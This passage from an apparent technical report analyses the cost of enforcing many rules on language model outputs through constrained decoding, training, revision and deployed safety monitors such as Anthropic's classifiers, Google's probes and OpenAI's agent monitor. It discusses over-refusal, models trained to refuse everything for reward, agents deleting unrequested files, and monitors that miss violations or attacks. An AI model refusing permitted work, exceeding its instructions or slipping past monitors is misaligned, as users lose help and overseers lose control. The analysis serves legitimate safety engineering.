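The first test of backtracking used a small model that completes sequences of brackets. When given beginnings where it tended to go wrong, the model succeeded 33% of the time. Erasing one token at the point of error raised this only to 37%, but erasing eight raised it to 79%, which suggests that the problem usually started before that point.

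In a more realistic test, CodeLlama wrote test cases for a simple Python function. With up to four backtracks of four tokens each, 71.4% of the requested cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling settings. With a checker that gave random scores, the figure was 66.3%, so the gain depended on backtracking in the right places.

### Combining many rules

Software often compiles a format rule into a finite automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. Each token moves the automaton to a new state, and masking excludes tokens that lead to states from which no valid output can be completed. An automaton that enforces two rules at once may need a state for every pair of their states. Combining automata with 10 and 20 states can produce one with 200, and combining k two-state automata can produce one with 2ᵏ.

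Required words cause this kind of growth because the combined automaton needs a different state for each set of required words that could have appeared so far. With 20 required words of one token each, it needs about a million states. Banned words need far fewer, because the standard Aho–Corasick construction turns a whole list into one automaton that grows only with the list's total length. The pharmacy could therefore ban hundreds of competitors' names.

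Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, measured how long a model takes to generate text that must include certain words. They had TinyLlama, a small model, write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each with five random required words. Their decoders keep several promising partial texts at each step and extend the most probable ones. One decoder kept separate candidates for every set of required words used so far and took 46.6 seconds per story. A simpler one grouped candidates by the number of required words used and took 21.2 seconds.

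The simpler decoder's workload grows only linearly with the number of required words, but it tended to use common words first and rare ones last. Its stories were also less probable under the model, typically by a factor of about 11. A correction for the difficulty of the remaining words removed the ordering bias and recovered a small part of the lost probability, with almost no extra time.

How software represents the rules can matter as much as how many there are. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* describes a function call that must include both members of at least one pair of fields. As the number of pairs grew, a deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time, grew exponentially, while a nondeterministic one, which can follow several routes at once, grew linearly. For a real database-query grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had about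 32,000 states, while the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic one. Nondeterminism helps with rules of the form "at least one of these", but if k words must all appear, even a nondeterministic automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states.

Memory can run out long before there are a million states. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a grammar for tool calls with 1,106 states. The grammar needed an 824 MB table of tokens, and standard software failed to compile it on a laptop chip, but a more compact method needed 3.4 MB. Building automata also takes time. In *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which enforces rules on plans, two automata took about 3 seconds to build for each task, although they didn't slow down generation. A company whose rules never change could build its automata once and reuse them.

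A system can run a separate filter for each rule instead of combining the automata. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) does this with CARS, running every filter on the current text and rejecting the draft as soon as one matches. The amount of checking then grows linearly with the number of rules instead of exponentially.

But a partial reply that can still satisfy each of two rules separately may not be able to satisfy both. Suppose a reply must contain a 12-token disclaimer and can't exceed 100 tokens. After 95 tokens without the disclaimer, the disclaimer checker allows the reply to continue because the disclaimer could still appear, and the length checker allows it because the reply could end now. But only five tokens remain, so the reply can't satisfy both rules. A combined automaton that tracks both, with about 1,300 states, would force the disclaimer to start no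 later than token 89. It would also show, before generation starts, whether two rules can never be satisfied together.

*Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) varied the number of rules in tests on synthetic data, using hidden Markov models, which are simpler than language models. The share of valid sequences rose from 87% with no rules to 91%, 95% and finally 100% as the researchers added more of the true rules. The decoder guaranteed compliance only with the rules it was given, so sequences could still break the others. The experiment does not show how the cost would grow for a language model.

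### Rules that depend on meaning

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes syntactic rules, which a formal language can express, from semantic rules, which concern qualities such as toxicity or politeness. Monitors for semantic rules are usually neural networks, and compiling even a single artificial neuron into a form that allows exact enforcement is NP-hard.

Running such a monitor on unfinished text doesn't solve the problem. A reply that begins "Some people take a double dose" may go on to recommend this or warn against it. An ideal prefix checker would allow the opening because a harmless ending exists, and would also allow almost anything else that a later sentence could correct. A monitor that rejected the opening as dangerous would block the warning too. Checking each token would also be slow. The faster monitor that Islam and colleagues tested took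 0.07 seconds per verdict, so 300 checks in sequence would take 21 seconds.

A decoder can instead make risky tokens less likely. The method in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) satisfied logical rules 100% of the time. For toxicity, it adjusted each token's probability using a classifier's prediction of how toxic the rest of the text would be, but this doesn't guarantee that the result is harmless.

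Ahmed and colleagues addressed toxicity with a list of banned words instead of a semantic rule. Their method, locally constrained resampling, starts with a complete text from the model. For each position, it calculates how likely every alternative token would be if the rest of the text stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent, which makes it practical to draw new texts that all obey the ban. It weights these texts to correct for the simplification and picks one at random according to the weights. The output never contains a banned word, and its distribution approaches the correct one as the method draws more texts.

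They tested it with Llama 3 8B on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of almost 100,000 openings for the model to continue. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. The table shows how often at least one of several continuations was toxic. The paper gives the number of continuations as 5 in one place and 25 in another.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
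| No constraint | 38.3% | 7.6% |
| Masking banned words | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| Locally constrained resampling | 28.0% | 6.4% |

Both methods used the same list of banned words, so the difference between them comes from how they enforced it. Masking can let a sentence build up to an insult and then replace only the last word. Locally constrained resampling takes the whole text into account, which favours sentences that weren't heading for a banned word. Fluency barely changed with either method.

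Even with the ban fully enforced, 28.0% of toxic prompts led to a toxic continuation, so the list was a poor substitute for the rule the researchers cared about. A list would work even less well for harmful advice, which can consist entirely of polite, ordinary words. For example, an AI could tell a pharmacy's customer to double a dose without using any word the pharmacy could reasonably ban.

The results also don't show an advantage over filter-and-resample, because Ahmed and colleagues didn't include it in this test. Resampling whole drafts against the same word list would produce exactly the distribution that their method approximates, so it should reduce toxicity about as much. A pharmacy could also replace the list with a toxicity monitor that checks finished drafts. This would address the meaning of the text directly but bring back the monitor's errors and the retries.

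## Making violations rarer through training and revision

Rules about meaning are hard to enforce with constrained decoding because the text must be checked before it is finished. Training avoids this problem because monitors can check complete responses, and training can then make those that pass more likely.

### When training pays for itself

If training divides the violation rate ε by c, it also divides the exponent kε by c. The mean number of attempts falls from e^(kε) to e^(kε/c), so

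attempts saved per request ≈ e^(kε) − e^(kε/c)

The saving grows quickly with the number of rules. For the table, we assume that a training run costs $100,000 and halves ε from 2% to 1%, and that each attempt costs one cent, including its checks.

| Constraints k | Attempts before | Attempts after | Attempts saved | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 36 million |
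| 100 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 million |
| 200 | 57 | 7.5 | 49 | 0.2 million |

With 100 rules and 10,000 requests a day, the company would recover its money in about seven months, which is too slow if it expects to replace the model or rewrite the rules before then.

These figures assume perfect monitors and no cap on attempts. In practice, monitors also reject some acceptable outputs, and training can't reduce the retries this causes. With a cap of five attempts and 100 rules, training saves only 1.4 attempts per request, so breaking even takes 7.2 million requests. But training also reduces the share of requests that go unanswered from 49% to 10%, which may be worth more to the company than the compute saved.

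The saving also depends on which prompts' pass rates improve. In the hypothetical service from earlier, 80% of prompts pass 90% of the time and the rest pass 5% of the time. Raising the easy prompts' pass rate to 100% would save an average of 0.09 attempts per request, while raising the hard prompts' pass rate from 5% to 10% would save 2.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable rules

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models scored over 20% higher on a test of format rules with 64 attempts than with one. This is a reason to expect the training to work, because the models could already produce compliant responses that they rarely wrote on the first try.

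Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, added up to six rules to ordinary requests and rewarded a model for each rule it satisfied. They used 29 new types of rule and the 25 types in IFEval, a standard test. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, a test with 58 types of rule left out of training. Failures fell by 59% on the familiar types and by 26% on the types left out of training.

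The gains on new types were uneven. Scores rose from 7% to 48% for rules about words, but only from 45% to 53% for rules about counting. Even with a familiar rule, models trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits below 20 than models trained on that lower range. A more recent model also improved by 24.7% on IFBench during reinforcement learning, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

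Training took about a day on eight GPUs, so the compute for a small model should cost far less than $100,000. Training a larger model would cost more. Training a model to follow safety rules would also cost more, because it requires carefully written examples and monitors that are harder to build than a word counter.

### Do the gains hold as rules accumulate?

In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) measured joint compliance with one to five rules before and after training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Pyatkin and colleagues' data and tested it on separate prompts from the same collection. The attempt counts in the table are calculated as if all prompts with the same number of rules were equally hard. The last column shows how much training reduced ln(1/s), the exact exponent that kε approximates when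 ε is small.

| Rules | Joint compliance before | Joint compliance after | Mean attempts | Exponent divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1% | 92.1% | 1.8 → 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 29.9% | 69.7% | 3.3 → 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 18.5% | 54.9% | 5.4 → 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 33.8% | 13.5 → 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 26.2% | 27 → 3.8 | 2.5 |

Training reduced the exponent by a smaller factor on longer lists, so a developer can't measure c with one rule and use that value for five rules. The number of attempts saved by training still grew with the length of the list, from 0.7 to 23.

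The choice of reward matters more as rules accumulate. If the model earns a reward only for satisfying every rule, it learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. At a pass rate of 3.7%, all the responses would fail in 74% of groups of eight. Rewarding the share of rules satisfied avoids this, but the model may never learn to follow one of the rules. In one of Yamashita and colleagues' experiments, a program had to print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and both for multiples of both. At one point in training with this reward, the programs passed 98% of the 60 tests on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of printing the correct output for 33, a multiple of both. A filter that required every test to pass would have rejected nearly all of them.

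The paper's proposed method ranks one response above another only if the first satisfies every rule the second does and at least one more. It reached 61.3% joint compliance overall, compared with 56.4% for an all-or-nothing reward and 57.1% for a reward based on the share of rules satisfied.

The best evidence for longer lists of rules comes from *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took existing responses, identified properties each one already had, and added these to the request as rules. This produced about 30,000 examples averaging 13.4 rules each. Programs check about a third of the rules, and a language model judges the rest, which concern things like style and tone. The researchers first trained small models to imitate the examples, then used reinforcement learning. The table gives joint compliance, with results from training on the original data for comparison.

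| Model | Rules per prompt | Original data | RECAST examples | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 19.5% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| | 10 | 5.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| | 15 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| | All available | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| | 10 | 7.0% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| | 15 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| | All available | 1.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |

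Training on long lists of constraints improved compliance with long lists but slightly reduced it with short ones. Reinforcement learning usually raised joint compliance further, but lowered it in three of the eight cases. Changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, and even the best result on the longest lists would require about 14 attempts per compliant output. Guo and colleagues drew the test prompts from the same collection as the training examples, but their models also improved on an outside benchmark, FollowBench. Llama's joint compliance on that benchmark was 55.4% after training on the original data and 61.8% after the full procedure.

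They also found that a model trained only on rules that programs check beat the comparison model on rules that need a judge, and the reverse was also true. This is encouraging for safety rules, which usually need a judge. Training transferred less well across list lengths, since models trained with at most 5, 10 or 15 rules did best on lists of about the same length.

None of these results comes close to 100 rules. The longest lists in *RECAST* have just over 30. More recent training data still uses short lists, with one to six rules per request in *MDP-GRPO* (2026) and two to six in *Rufus-Air* (2026).

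### GUARD: training first, then filtering

Training can't guarantee compliance, however well it works. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that standard fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a model that could write a forbidden text before training still can afterwards.

They also prove a limit on matching the ideal distribution, which is the original model's distribution restricted to permitted outputs. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for some model and some quickly checkable rule, no efficient token-by-token model has exactly the ideal distribution. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions are quick to check.

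The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. A model with the ideal distribution would never begin with an unsolvable puzzle. Its token probabilities would therefore quickly reveal whether a given puzzle had a solution, which the assumption rules out. The theorem limits how well a model can comply while keeping the original variety of outputs. A model could still always comply by writing the same permitted sentence every time.

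Their method, GUARD, trains a model towards the ideal distribution and then filters its outputs. Theorem 2 describes what happens to the remaining error:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + ln(1/s)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, g is the ideal distribution, a′ is the trained model's distribution, and g′ is the distribution after filtering. The trained model's total error splits into the distortion that remains after filtering and a term for retries. Bringing the trained model closer to the ideal limits both.

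In the earlier example with four replies, A and D break a rule, only 40% of drafts pass, and the ideal is 75% B and 25% C. Suppose training changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 10%, 54%, 26% and 10%. The mean number of attempts falls from 2.5 to 1.25, but the filter now delivers B 67.5% of the time and C 32.5%. Nearly all the remaining error in the theorem comes from retries, which account for 0.223 of the total 0.237, while the departure from the ideal mix of B and C accounts for 0.013, allowing for rounding.

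In the first experiment, the small model Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. GUARD raised the acceptance probability from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average number of attempts per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. Counting only samples, GUARD made up for the 800,000 used in training after about 1,850 accepted texts. In the second experiment, GPT-2 had to write a positive ending for a story with a negative opening, and GUARD raised the acceptance probability from 0.005 to 0.306.

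Asking the model to use the word "amazing" also raised acceptance, but the model tended to put the word near the beginning and wrote less varied texts. GUARD's texts stayed close to the ideal distribution.

Each experiment used a single rule that the original model rarely satisfied, whereas a pharmacy has many rules that its assistant usually satisfies. Theorem 2 still applies, because satisfying all k rules can be treated as a single rule, but the experiments don't show how much training this would take. GUARD also guarantees only that outputs pass the checker. A classifier judged the story endings, so every ending was guaranteed a high score from the classifier but might not be happy.

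### Repairing a draft instead of starting again

Targeted revision keeps the rejected draft and changes only what broke a rule. Suppose a draft breaks one of k rules. The revision fixes it with probability f, and breaks each of the other rules with probability d, independently. Then

chance that the revision passes = f(1 − d)ᵏ⁻¹

If a fresh attempt breaks each of k rules independently with probability ε, it passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. Suppose ε is 2%, and a revision fixes a broken rule with probability f = 80% and breaks each rule the draft satisfied with probability d = 0.5%. With five rules, a fresh attempt passes 90% of the time, and a revision of a draft that broke one rule passes 78% of the time. With 100 rules, these figures fall to 13% and 49%, and revision remains the better option as long as d is below about 1.8%. Its advantage is larger on prompts that keep failing, because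 a fresh attempt at them is less likely to pass than the average suggests. But a rejected draft in this example breaks 2.3 of the 100 rules on average, and a revision has to fix them all, which makes it less likely to pass than when only one rule is broken.

Models differ greatly in how well they fix reported violations. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations after detailed feedback, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

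Repairs can also break what was right. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) calculates the net accuracy gain from a round of revision as the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. *ORSMT* (2026) measured both kinds of change in programs written by language models to solve optimisation problems. Before any repair, 256 of 951 programs had no missing or extra constraints, which here are conditions in the problem, such as a limit on a factory's capacity. After repair, the number fell to 227 with the paper's own method, and to 176 and 159 with two others. These counts after repair cover proposed repairs, before a further step to select which ones to adopt. A filter would do less damage because it wouldn't send a compliant draft for repair, but it should still rerun every monitor on the revised draft, including those that passed the original.

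Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that repairs can do harm. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied all the program-checked rules in 11.4% of their test prompts on average, but in 7.0% with a published add-on that checks and revises responses.

Specifying what a repair may change can limit the damage. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) turns each diagnosis into a contract that lists the places the model may edit, the content it must preserve and the tests the result must pass. If an edit in one place requires a change elsewhere, the list includes both places. *ConWriter* (2026) does something similar for stories, rewriting individual sentences and then rechecking the scene. At the pharmacy, a contract could let the model rewrite the sentence about doses but not the tracking link.

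Precise feedback also makes violations rarer. In *ContextCov* (2026), coding agents that received exact reports of broken rules while they worked finished without violations 88.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% for agents without feedback and 50.3% for agents that received a language model's critique instead of exact reports. The poor result with critiques is a concern for safety rules, because their monitors are often language models too.

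Models don't always fix violations, even when told exactly what they are. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a complete and correct list of violations after every draft, for up to eight revisions. The rules concerned length, required words and sentence structure. Average success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill at revising was partly separate from skill at writing the first draft. Given the same drafts to revise, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than other small models.

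Depending on the type of rule, between 79% and 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word, and runs that had repeated themselves were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation often stopped the repetition but rarely led to success. For Llama, it raised the success rate of stuck runs by 11 points, to only 22%. A system could therefore stop revising when a draft repeats and generate a new one instead, although the study didn't test this.

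Direct comparisons with resampling are less favourable to revision, but they come from mathematics and code. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found that accurate error messages could help a model repair a formal proof, but that seeing its failed proof made it do worse. Up to 64 successive repairs did no better than resampling with the same number of tokens. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found resampling better for small coding models, while *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that the better choice depends on the model. A failed proof may rest on a bad idea that a new attempt would avoid. Repair has a better chance when the rest of the output is fine, as in a delivery message that includes a stranger's phone number.

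### Side effects of training

Training a model to follow rules can make its answers worse. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu this way, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain words, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the required words in bold.

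To fix this, the researchers added a second reward for answering the request well. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the score on unseen rules dropped from 44.6% to 30%, leaving less than a quarter of the original gain. They consider how to balance the two rewards an open question.

Improving compliance with one kind of rule can also reduce compliance with another. During Guo and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the share of responses that satisfied every program-checked rule rose from 4.8% to 10.9%. The share that satisfied every judged rule rose from 54% to 57.5% halfway through, then fell to 55.5%. The loss is small, but it would not have shown up in an average over all the rules, so a developer should track each rule separately.

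Training a model to avoid safety violations may make it refuse more often, and experiments with format rules are a poor guide to this risk. Training on format rules discourages refusals because they break most of those rules, having the wrong length and lacking the required words. But a refusal satisfies almost every safety rule, so a model rewarded only for avoiding violations could earn the maximum reward by refusing every request. The developer would see fewer retries, while customers would get less help. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, even a cautious system prompt greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. A reward for helpfulness should counteract this, especially if the training includes harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

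Training on a monitor's verdicts rewards whatever the monitor passes, including violations it misses. Suppose the violation rate per rule, ε, is 2% and the monitors miss a tenth of violations. If training eliminated only the violations they catch, ε would fall to about 0.2% and retries would almost disappear. But with 100 rules, about 18% of delivered replies would still break at least one, the same share as before training. That share would rise if training made the missed violations more common.

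Guo and colleagues reply that their judge agreed with people about 90% of the time, and that averaging over more than ten rules reduces the effect of its mistakes. Averaging helps with random mistakes but not with a violation that the judge misses every time. To detect such violations, a developer needs a check that played no part in the training, such as a separate monitor or people reading a sample of accepted replies.

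## What deployed systems report

Training doesn't prevent every violation, so developers keep monitors running on their finished products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described monitors for their main models, mostly aimed at requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The published figures show how often these monitors refuse real or realistic requests and how much compute they need. The figures contain little about retries, because these systems mostly block a prompt or stop an answer instead of generating a new one.

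### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two monitors for Anthropic's Claude models. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the reply at every token and ends it if the score passes a threshold. Both were trained on example conversations that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content.

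The prototype classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had prioritized resistance to attack above everything else. For the next version, they added many more categories of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model. With a constitution limited to chemical weapons, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked 95% of a set of attacks, while the model's own training blocked 14%.

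An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals, so sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The rate is also partly a design choice, because Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under preset limits. One of those limits was 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

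With the same improved method and a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A wider list of forbidden topics probably brings more harmless conversations close to a forbidden topic, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those from GPQA, the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier. If 1% of conversations were as hard to judge as the GPQA questions, they would account for about 0.26 of the 0.38 points. A research chemist would then run into the classifiers often, though most users would hardly notice them. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the researchers attribute the problem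 to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry.

### How the successor cut the compute

Anthropic reports that its second system adds roughly 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. The underlying paper compares four designs, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The compute column includes only compute used by the safeguards.

| Design | Safeguard compute | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
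|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the prompt classifier with one that judges the reply alongside the prompt. This gave better protection but took 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one saw only the exchanges the smaller one flagged. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share p of exchanges reaches the second stage, then

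mean cost per exchange = c₁ + p · c₂

In this cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and p was about 10%. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything, with 77% of that going to the first stage. Escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, so any large saving had to come from the first stage. (The table shows a bigger drop, from 150% to 27.8%, because the researchers also moved to a newer and more efficient classifier, which reduced compute threefold by itself.)

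The first stage of the final design is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the internal numbers that Claude already computes for every token. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. That makes c₁ practically zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 5.5% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic, about an eighth of the earlier 43%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

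The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, but the production test used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier of fixed size adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model, so a company with a small assistant shouldn't expect an increase as low as 1%.

A cascade also differs from a stack in which any monitor can reject, because a false positive from the probe doesn't have to end in a refusal. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, all of which would have been refused if the probe could reject by itself at that threshold. The system refused only 0.05% of traffic, or about one escalation in 110. The final score for an escalated exchange combines the probe and the larger classifier in nearly equal parts. Together they caught more attacks than either did alone at the same refusal rate, probably because their scores were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers.

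The probe scores each reply while the user is reading it, so one stray high score would be enough to interrupt a 500-token reply. To make this less likely, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in deployment.

### Did refusals really fall by 87%?

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but in the table the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final design refused about a third less than that, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The cascade and the probe greatly reduced compute, but most of the fall in refusals probably came from other changes, such as the thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds for the first two designs so that 0.1% of WildChat conversations would be refused.

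The two headline rates also have different units, since the 0.38 points are extra refusals per conversation and the paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused. If each conversation contained eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations would have at least one refusal.

Some of the queries may have been flagged correctly, so the true rate of false refusals could be lower than 0.05%. The test was a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system runs on live traffic but doesn't act on its results. It ran for a month from December 2025, so its result is far less subject to sampling error than one based on 19 conversations.

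Real traffic doesn't reveal the miss rate unless someone finds the violations that got through. Cunningham and colleagues used paid testers, who spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. That is encouraging, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to rank the designs. These counts also don't measure what share of ordinary violations a monitor would miss.

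### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but the error rates below come from offline tests.

Their cascade has two thresholds. A prompt with a low probe score passes, one with a high score gets flagged, and anything in between goes to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text and decides. Sending about 8% of cases to the larger model gave a lower error than using the probe or the larger model alone, though the error bars overlap. The test included collections of attacks, which are rare in real use, so the share sent to the larger model in production could be quite different. Because a high score is final, the larger model can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes, though it might in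 Anthropic's design.

The paper's combined error score gives false positives on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses, so a score of 2% doesn't mean that 2% of prompts got the wrong verdict. The separate false positive rates are more useful here. They cover Gemini 2.5 Flash judging every prompt and the probe that the researchers selected for further experiments, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

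| Harmless prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |

As with chemistry, the mistakes mostly affect people who work in the field. Judging by the percentages, the last row seems to be based on only 61 conversations, so its figures are rough. Across five collections of harmful prompts, the probe missed 2% to 42%, and the larger model missed 6% to 21%.

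False positive rates also depended on prompt length. One of the rejected designs flagged 1.1% of harmless short coding prompts but 82% of harmless long ones. Its training prompts were all short, because training on long ones was 22 times as expensive. A developer who tested the monitor only on short prompts would have thought it was nearly ready to use.

These probes read only what the user sends, so resampling can't rescue a prompt that one of them wrongly blocks.

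### OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a monitor for a different problem, an agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the monitor reads the model's written reasoning and actions along with the conversation. The monitor covers external use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure to compare with Anthropic's 1%.

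The monitor runs alongside the agent, which avoids the delay of checking each step before it happens, but a harmful action may be over before the monitor reacts. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can review what happened and resume. The monitor does not cover requests through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and some other requests trigger only an alert.

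OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitor can flag legitimate work. Even so, it tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the task. This limits filter-and-resample, which works on drafts because discarding one has no outside effect. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't undo the action by trying again.

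OpenAI also monitors for misuse. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model, trained to reason about the safety rules, decides whether to block the reply. For higher-risk uses, the system can pause the text on the user's screen when the model's internal activity looks suspicious, run a separate check, and resume if the content is harmless. A false positive at this stage therefore only delays the reply briefly.

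Training reduced the number of violations that Astra's monitors have to catch. OpenAI tested the model without its monitors on biology prompts drawn from synthetic data, adversarial testing and real use. The share of unsafe responses to the most serious prompts fell from 5.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Training on safety rules is likely to have this side effect, but the increase here was small compared with the drop in unsafe responses.

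In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also did better in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so better behaviour probably explains part of the drop. But some of it could come from missed misbehaviour. In other tests, a monitor with access to the full record of a task judged Astra's behaviour less accurately than Sol's at most output lengths, and in Iyengar's tests the miss rate changed with the generator.

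### From one system to twenty

Each of these systems covers only a few areas of risk, so a company that wanted similar protection in 20 areas might run 20 separate systems. The table extrapolates from the published rates using the earlier formula for independent mistakes, and it counts every refusal as a mistake.

| Refusal rate of one system | 5 systems | 20 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
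| 0.05% (Anthropic's 2026 system) | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.38% (first system, chemical weapons) | 1.9% | 7.3% | 32% |
| 1.74% (same method, four kinds of weapon) | 8.4% | 30% | 83% |

Compute also adds up across systems. Twenty systems would raise the total to 5.7 times the compute of generation alone if each added 23.7%, and to 1.2 times if each added 1%. Twenty probes could use the same internal activations with almost no extra compute, but if each independently escalated 5.5% of traffic, 68% of exchanges would go to at least one larger classifier.

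For 20 systems, the refusal totals would be only slightly higher if no mistakes overlapped (7.6% and 1.0%), but could be as low as 0.38% and 0.05% if they all did. Some overlap seems likely, since a question about toxins could trigger both a chemical and a biological classifier, and classifiers trained in the same way probably make some of the same mistakes. This reasoning applies to systems that only judge text. Safeguards that change how the model answers can together cause refusals that none of them causes alone, as happened in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

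A few classifiers can also enforce many rules. Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution forbids a range of activities, from acquiring restricted chemicals to evading export controls, and lists dozens of permitted topics. A single pair of classifiers enforces all of it. A pharmacy with 100 written rules might need only a handful of classifiers, and its false refusals would depend on how many separate checks each reply must pass.

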